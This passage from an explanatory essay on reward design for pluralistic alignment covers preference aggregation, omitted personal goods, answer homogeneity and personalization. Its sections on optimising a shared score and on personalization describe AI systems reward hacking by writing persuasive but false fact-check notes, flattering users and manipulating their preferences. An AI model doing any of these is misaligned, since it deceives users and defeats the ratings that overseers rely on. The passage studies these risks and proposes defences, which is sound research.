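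Blair and Larson also consider choosing a statement by lottery, using the probabilities that maximise the product of people's expected utilities. If the 60% and the 40% in the opening example each got nothing from the other's preferred answer, this rule would pick A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Changing B's value to the 40% from 5 to 50 would make no difference, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't affect which lottery has the largest product. The rule avoids comparing how strongly people feel, but it depends on what counts as zero for each of them.

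The lottery also guarantees that no group could do better by taking its share of the probability and assigning it independently. This protects minorities from always losing, but the chosen statement may be one that most people reject. Blair and Larson advise treating their methods' output as material for discussion rather than a binding decision.

### Optimising a shared score

A score that works well for choosing among ordinary answers can fail when a system is trained to maximize it, partly because of prediction error. Suppose a note writer produces 1,000 drafts whose true intercepts are all 0.1, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-rated draft will typically have a predicted intercept of about 0.42, just above X's threshold for display. Training would then reinforce whatever made the reward model overrate that draft.

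Human raters would catch that kind of mistake and rate the note low, but they won't catch their own mistakes. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI systems learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are false. Suppose a false claim lowers a note's score by 0.3 when raters notice it, but they notice only one time in five. On average, the claim lowers the score by 0.06. If it also makes the note more convincing and so adds 0.1, training will favour including it.

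Bridging gives some protection against false claims, because the side a claim hurts has a reason to check it. It gives much less protection against a falsehood that suits both sides or that neither has any reason to question. An invented statistic about the safety of a kitchen appliance could win approval from both left and right. More capable systems could make this worse by assembling an impressive set of sources for almost any claim.

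The field test can't show how serious this danger is, because the AI writer wasn't trained to raise its notes' ratings. The AI notes cited sources with somewhat better credibility ratings than the human notes did. But among ratings that were less than fully helpful, raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%). These percentages reflect raters' opinions, so they wouldn't include errors that a persuasive writer could hide from raters.

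Li and colleagues suggest having two AI systems help raters, one attacking a note's evidence and the other defending it. The rater would then judge specific objections instead of relying on how convincing the note sounds. This could make someone more likely to notice a false claim, provided the attacking system finds the flaw and the rater can tell which system is right.

Another defence is to lower the reward when the evidence behind it conflicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the range was wide for answers that did well on one and badly on the other. Scoring such answers cautiously made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The same approach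 could penalise answers that divide raters. But Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous choices to reliably measure how much people's rewards differ, so a developer would need to record who made each choice.

With the rubric method, a system can exploit any behaviour that the rubric leaves out. Gaebler and colleagues chose the best answers from a fixed set, which limits how far a model can go to get a high score. They leave open whether the reward would still work under reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new answers and learning from their scores.

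Collecting fresh human ratings throughout training would expose some of these failures, but people can rate only so many notes. Li and Bakker cite a report from May 2026 that eight AI writers were producing half of the notes on X. If those writers keep adding notes faster than the community adds raters, each note will get fewer ratings, and good notes will be less likely to reach the threshold.

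## What is lost when personal goods are left out

Even if a developer measures the shared component perfectly and no system can exploit the score, the reward gives no credit for personal goods. Training will therefore remove these goods whenever they compete with shared goods for something limited, such as space in an answer.

### How an omitted good disappears

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward depends on only some of them. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its minimum.

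The proof is by contradiction. If a missing attribute were above its minimum in the final state, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the reward, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. The reward would go up, so the state couldn't have been final.

How much harm this does depends on the minimum value of the missing attributes. A second theorem shows that optimisation eventually leaves the person below any given level of utility if two conditions hold. First, for every such level, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, the minimum of a missing attribute must be low enough. Compactness is plausible when attributes have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of an attribute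 brings less benefit for the resources it uses.

At worst, a grieving user who hoped for words of faith gets a reply without any, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. Leaving out other personal goods can do much more harm. If one user in a thousand has a severe peanut allergy, a reward for recipes that everyone enjoys gives no credit for leaving peanuts out, and that user could die.

The theorems also assume that every attribute takes something away from the rest of the answer. Using someone's name in a greeting takes away almost nothing, so a shared reward would neither encourage it nor eliminate it.

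Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In one, the machine holds the attributes missing from the reward at their starting levels, so any rise in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain for the person. In the other, the person keeps revising the reward to include whichever attributes currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. The penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its starting point is a rough version of the first remedy. But the penalty restrains every kind of change, and it protects a personal good only if the starting model already provided it.

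### When leaving out personal goods is cheap

Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 units to divide between a public good s, which both enjoy in full, and personal goods p1 and p2. Ana's utility is √s + √p1 and Ben's is √s + √p2. An AI rewarded only for s puts all 10 units into it, which gives each person a utility of √10, about 3.16.

The sum of their utilities is highest when s gets four times as much as each personal good, because a unit of s benefits two people and each extra unit of any good is worth less than the one before. This gives s = 6.67 and p1 = p2 = 1.67, and each person gets a utility of 2.58 + 1.29 = 3.87. Rewarding only s loses about 18% of the possible utility.

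Holding the personal goods constant would avoid most of this loss. If Ana and Ben start with 2 units of each good and 4 units unspent, an AI rewarded only for s would put the 4 units into s and leave the personal goods unchanged. Each would then get √6 + √2, or about 3.86.

With n people, the fraction lost is 1 − √(n/(n + 1)), regardless of the budget. This fraction shrinks as the group grows because each unit of the public good benefits more people.

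The result changes if each person has to consume the shared good separately, as they would food. Suppose everyone has 5 units of their own. Splitting them evenly between the shared kind of good and the personal good gives each person 2 × √2.5, or 3.16. Putting all 5 into the shared kind gives √5, or 2.24, which is 29% less regardless of the number of people.

| Number of people | Loss if everyone enjoys the same units | Loss if each person needs their own |
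|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 29% |
| 10 | 5% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 29% |

People lose little when personal goods are left out of an output that many of them use, such as a fact-checking note read by thousands, but they lose a lot when each output goes to one person. A paragraph of general advice in Ana's answer does nothing for Ben, so her loss is the same whether the service has two users or a billion.

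The loss also depends on how much people value personal goods. If they valued these goods three times as much, so that Ana's utility was √s + 3√p1, the loss in the public case with ten people would be 27% instead of 5%.

An average of everyone's utility avoids the loss in the first example because it still contains p1 and p2. But a pooled reward for chatbot answers doesn't depend on who receives each answer. Suppose ten raters with ten different personal goods score an answer written for Ana. Only Ana values the personal part, so the average score is √s + √p/10. Maximising this puts 4.95 of the 5 units into the shared part, and Ana gets 2.45 instead of the 3.16 she would get from an even split.

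### Minorities, private aims and variety

If 70 of 100 grieving users want a secular reply and 30 want a religious one, a reward that always produces secular replies harms only the 30 who want a religious one.

Leaving out personal goods can make every user worse off. Suppose 100 users have 100 different hobbies, and each would understand statistics better through examples from their own. An example about sailing helps one person and bores the other 99, and the same is true of every other hobby. A shared reward will therefore favour bland examples that everybody can follow, and all 100 users will learn a little less than they would have from examples about their own hobbies.

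Variety can also disappear without anyone getting a worse answer. If a thousand pupils ask for a poem about time, each may be happy with the poem they get, even if the poems are nearly the same. People who read many of the poems, such as the teacher, lose that variety. Personalised rewards wouldn't prevent this if the pupils had similar tastes.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in output. With the usual penalty for drift, a fully trained system's odds of producing answer A instead of B are

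starting odds × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the pooled reward for A is about 0.85 higher than for B. If the system starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.1, it will end up giving A about 99.98% of the time, even though 30% of raters prefer B.

### How varied language models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. They turned the answers into embeddings and measured how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

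When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped only somewhat, since 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

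These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar 50 people's answers would be. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those answers were mostly to different requests, and Jiang and colleagues present the figure only as a guide to the scale. They also don't establish why the models' answers are alike. Similar training data, or training one model on another's answers, could make models alike even if their rewards were different. The study is good evidence that models' answers have little variety, but not that pooled rewards are the cause.

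Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. They checked how well the scores from reward models and other automatic judges correlated with the average human rating. The correlations were substantially lower for answers of similar quality and for answers the raters disagreed about.

Part of that drop would occur even if the reward models were equally accurate everywhere, because correlations fall when there is less variation to predict. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the answers' average ratings and 0.75 for a reward model's errors, which gives a correlation of 0.80. If the average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.5, errors of the same size would give a correlation of 0.55. Average ratings may vary less among answers that divide people, because high and low ratings cancel out.

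Even so, these errors can reduce the variety of answers. If people like two answers equally on average but the reward model scores one 0.5 higher, a system trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 will produce that answer about 148 times as often as the other.

Zhang and colleagues directly compared the variety of models' answers with the variety of people's preferences. They used two dimensions that account for much of the difference in values around the world: traditional and religious versus secular and rational values, and an emphasis on economic and physical security versus an emphasis on self-expression. Their 15,000 survey respondents chose between answers written to represent different positions on these dimensions, while 21 language models wrote their own answers to the same everyday prompts. GPT-4o classified the models' answers on both dimensions. When tested on the answers written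 for the survey, it matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, while people's scores centred on the middle and spread in every direction. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region the models covered. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers.

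The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. Each person's two scores together are based on at most about 14 choices, because about 14 of their 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions and the comparison leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer. Scores based on so few choices would vary by chance even if people had the same values, whereas each model's score is an average over all the prompts. But chance doesn't explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way.

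The models could produce other answers when asked. On average across models, only 15% of ordinary four-answer samples included a traditional answer, and 30% included a security-minded one. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that reflected diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. A developer can therefore recover some of the missing variety without retraining the model.

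### Acceptable answers that do not win

A reward can also favour one answer when people would have accepted several. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that has to say when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. People may reasonably give either year, depending on which event they have in mind.

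The researchers showed 20 Malaysian participants answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants independently marked each answer as acceptable or not, accepting as many as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by at least two participants. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the other accepted answers.

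The 79% figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which is important in itself, but it doesn't show that they agreed about which ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had done so at random, each answer would have had a 72% chance of approval from at least two of three people, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. Under a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had at least two answers that all three participants accepted. Random acceptance would give about 18%, so this is at most weak evidence of agreement about particular answers.

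Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. An ordinary one would score the second-best answer slightly lower rather than discard it, and later training would make that answer rare. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for best, so the "winner" depended on how the researchers broke ties.

Still, the study suggests a useful change in how developers collect judgements: letting raters accept both 1957 and 1963 instead of making them choose. Raters who appear to disagree when forced to pick one year may all accept both. A chatbot could then give both years and explain the difference in a sentence, which would add very little reading.

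### A shared wish for room

A defender of shared rewards could reply that people with different aims may all want each user to get help with their own goals. This wish would then be part of the shared component and would be a reason to protect personal goods.

The wish may not be universal. PRISM participants disagreed widely about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, and someone who thinks that other people's religious practices are harmful may not want a chatbot to support them. A developer who followed Dworkin in excluding external preferences would also have to exclude this wish, because it concerns how other people live.

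The system couldn't learn what each person wants even from a wish that everyone shares. Suppose it sets aside half of a five-unit answer for the user's personal good but has to guess what that is. The user gets a value of 3.16 if the guess is correct and 1.58 if it is wrong. An answer containing only shared goods would give 2.24, so setting aside the space is better on average only if the system guesses correctly more than 41% of the time.

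Rewarding a system for following instructions solves this problem for users who say what they want. A rater can judge whether a prayer meets a user's request without wanting to say the prayer. But someone who writes only "I'm struggling with a loss" hasn't asked for anything religious. The system could ask a question, offer two short replies or refer to something the user said earlier. A reward would have to give it credit for doing this well.

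### A shared floor with personal weights above it

Another reply is to give the reward two layers. The first sets a minimum standard for shared goods such as accuracy and safety. Among the answers that meet this standard, the system then chooses the one that best fits the user's own weights. In a weighted sum, a very strong personal preference could outweigh an answer's inaccuracy, but the minimum standard prevents this.

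In the example with 5 units per person, a strict floor might reserve 4 units for the shared good and leave 1 for the personal good. The user then gets √4 + √1 = 3, which is 5% below the best result. The first unit of a good is worth the most, so a small allowance for personal goods avoids most of the loss.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes boundaries for this kind of design, which she calls bounded personalization.

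| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt to the user | Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive subjects, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, protection of other people |

Her guiding principle is that behaviour that affects other people should be universal, while behaviour that mainly affects the user can vary. The principle works well for clear cases. For example, a doctor and a patient can be given explanations at different levels, but both should be told the correct dose.

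It is less helpful for the grieving user, because the wish for words of faith involves religion and a vulnerable moment as well as tone. The reply therefore falls in the middle category, where the developer still has to decide what the safeguards allow. Flattery is also partly a matter of tone, so the system could give a user who likes praise more and more of it without breaking the rule on accuracy. For example, it could discuss the strengths of a business plan at length and mention the risks only briefly.

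The upper layer also needs weights that reflect what each user wants. Reward Basis Decomposition found no benefit from personal weights, but *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) found that individual models can do better when people interpret a value differently.

In one study, 21 people watched the same 50 scenes of a simulated agent gathering apples on land it shared with other agents, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. A model trained on 30 of one person's judgements predicted the rest of that person's judgements with a balanced accuracy of 59%. A single model trained on everyone's judgements reached 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. People had quite different ideas of respect. Some cared only about whether the agent stayed on its own land, while others considered up to seven features of its behaviour.

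In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in accidents where every option could hurt someone. They agreed more often than people in the first study, with a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.34. When the models received each accident as a list of features, the individual models reached 79% and the pooled model 77%. When the models learned from pictures, which requires more data, the individual models reached 67% and the pooled model 77%.

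These results support pooling when people mostly agree and individual data is scarce. The first study probably exaggerates how badly pooling does in other cases. A kappa of 0.34 means one person's judgements help predict another's, so a pooled model that had learned the task properly should have beaten guessing.

The researchers also let each participant discuss their reasons with a language model, which then used the conversation to predict their judgements. In the first study, its predictions reached 68% accuracy with four example scenes per person. In the second, they reached 65% with six, compared with 53% for a similar method without the discussion. The models trained on 30 judgements did better. Asking people for their reasons may therefore be a more efficient way to learn personal weights than collecting more comparisons, at least when people disagree about what a word such as "respectful"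 means.

### Rewards that match the disagreement

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues replace the single reward with a small set of weighted rewards. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the rewards that score A above B have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer A. If 70% of raters prefer A, that total should be 0.7.

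The error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs of answers. A single reward that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.3², or 0.09, on a 70 to 30 split.

They prove that a small set can be nearly calibrated however many people it represents, for the same reason that opinion polls work. If we could choose k raters at random and use their own rewards, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer A. This is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, the typical error would be 10 percentage points or less, whether they represented a thousand people or a billion.

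In practice, developers can't observe anyone's full reward, so the researchers train the rewards one at a time, each to correct the errors the earlier ones leave. They tested this on four datasets, one with simulated raters. In many cases, two to four rewards were better calibrated on new prompts than any single reward could be, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

The comparison counts each reward as favoring one answer or the other, so a single reward can't represent a split. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can represent a 70 to 30 disagreement through the difference between the scores it gives the two answers. The advantage of a set of rewards comes later, when the developer trains a separate system on each one. One of these systems then still gives the minority's preferred answer, which a system trained on a single reward for everyone would almost never give.

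Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the systems. A chatbot could show several answers or combine them, choose the system that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a system at random according to the weights.

Random choice restores variety but can make people worse off on average. If 70% of grieving users want a secular reply and 30% want a religious one, always giving the secular reply satisfies 70% of them. Choosing at random in the same proportions satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, on average. Users who want a religious reply now have a 30% chance of getting one, but those who want a secular reply get the wrong one 30% of the time. Matching replies to users could satisfy everybody, but this requires information about what each person wants.

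The method doesn't use raters' identities, so it can also combine preferences in the wrong way. Suppose half the raters want short, formal answers and half want long, informal ones, and all of them care more about length. For every pair of these four kinds of answer, the raters split evenly:

- short and formal
- short and informal
- long and formal
- long and informal

They would split just as evenly if half wanted short, informal answers and half wanted long, formal ones. A set of rewards fitted to this second pattern would be perfectly calibrated to the first population, but no system trained on those rewards would produce anybody's favourite answer. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which preferences come from the same person.

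They also prove that a developer can remove extreme rewards, meaning those that disagree with the population far more than the best single reward does, while worsening calibration only by a limited amount. This could remove a reward that encourages dangerous behaviour. But a reward may also look extreme because it represents a small minority, and removing it would bring back the loss that the set of rewards was meant to prevent.

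In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe another use for a small collection of systems. A developer trains a portfolio that contains a nearly optimal system for each of a wide range of combining rules, such as taking the average or the lowest score, instead of choosing one rule in advance. People can then compare how the systems behave before deciding which trade-off they prefer.

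### The case for personalized preferences

Gârbacea argues that developers should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones, because the "average user" may not resemble anyone. Suppose people have ten independent preferences about answers, such as length and formality, and 60% favour the more popular option on each. A system that always follows the majority would suit most people on most of these preferences, but only 0.6% of people on all ten.

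She thinks personalization can help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else's answers worse. She also rejects the argument that current systems are good enough because many users are satisfied, since those users haven't tried a system fitted to them. As evidence that they might notice a difference, she cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models. Those gains show that information about a user can improve performance on its tasks, but not that a learned reward can reflect what is good for that user.

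Critics worry most about manipulation. A system that knows which arguments and emotional appeals work on Ana can use them to sell her something or to change what she wants. Changing her preferences could even raise the ratings she later gives it, because simpler wishes are easier to satisfy. Gârbacea takes the danger seriously but replies that aggregated systems also influence people, by making them more alike. She cites research in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

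That is a cost of uniform systems, but it doesn't make personal manipulation safer. A researcher can test the behaviour that users encounter when they all share one system, but if each user has a different one, the target may be the only person who sees the manipulation. Gârbacea recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete their profiles, along with independent audits and tests that try to make the system adapt in harmful ways. These measures would help Ana find something false in her profile, but they would do less about flattery that she enjoys and doesn't want to correct.

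Personalizing a model seems to require a manageable amount of computing. Developers can add a small set of adjustable parameters for each user to a common model, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these sets from one graphics processor. They can also describe the user's preferences in the prompt, which requires no training. Learning an accurate description is harder, and the data it requires can reveal a person's health, politics or sexual orientation even if the person never mentions these things.

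Personal rewards also don't settle conflicts between users. In the example with public and personal goods, suppose each person has 5 units and a system that divides them to maximise only that person's utility. A unit spent on the public good benefits everybody, but each system counts only the benefit to its own user and relies on the others to contribute. The table gives each person's utility when no system could raise its user's utility by changing its own choice.

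| Number of people | Reward for the public good only | A separate reward for each person | Reward for everyone's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 4.26 | 7.42 |

For two people, separate rewards are better than counting only the public good. For ten, they are much worse, because the ten systems together put only 4.5 of their 50 units into the public good, and the best amount is about 45.5. The same could happen if everyone's assistant posted claims to a shared website and checking them first didn't benefit the assistant's own user. Personal weights are safest for answers that only one person uses. If many people rely on something, the reward has to include its value to all of them.
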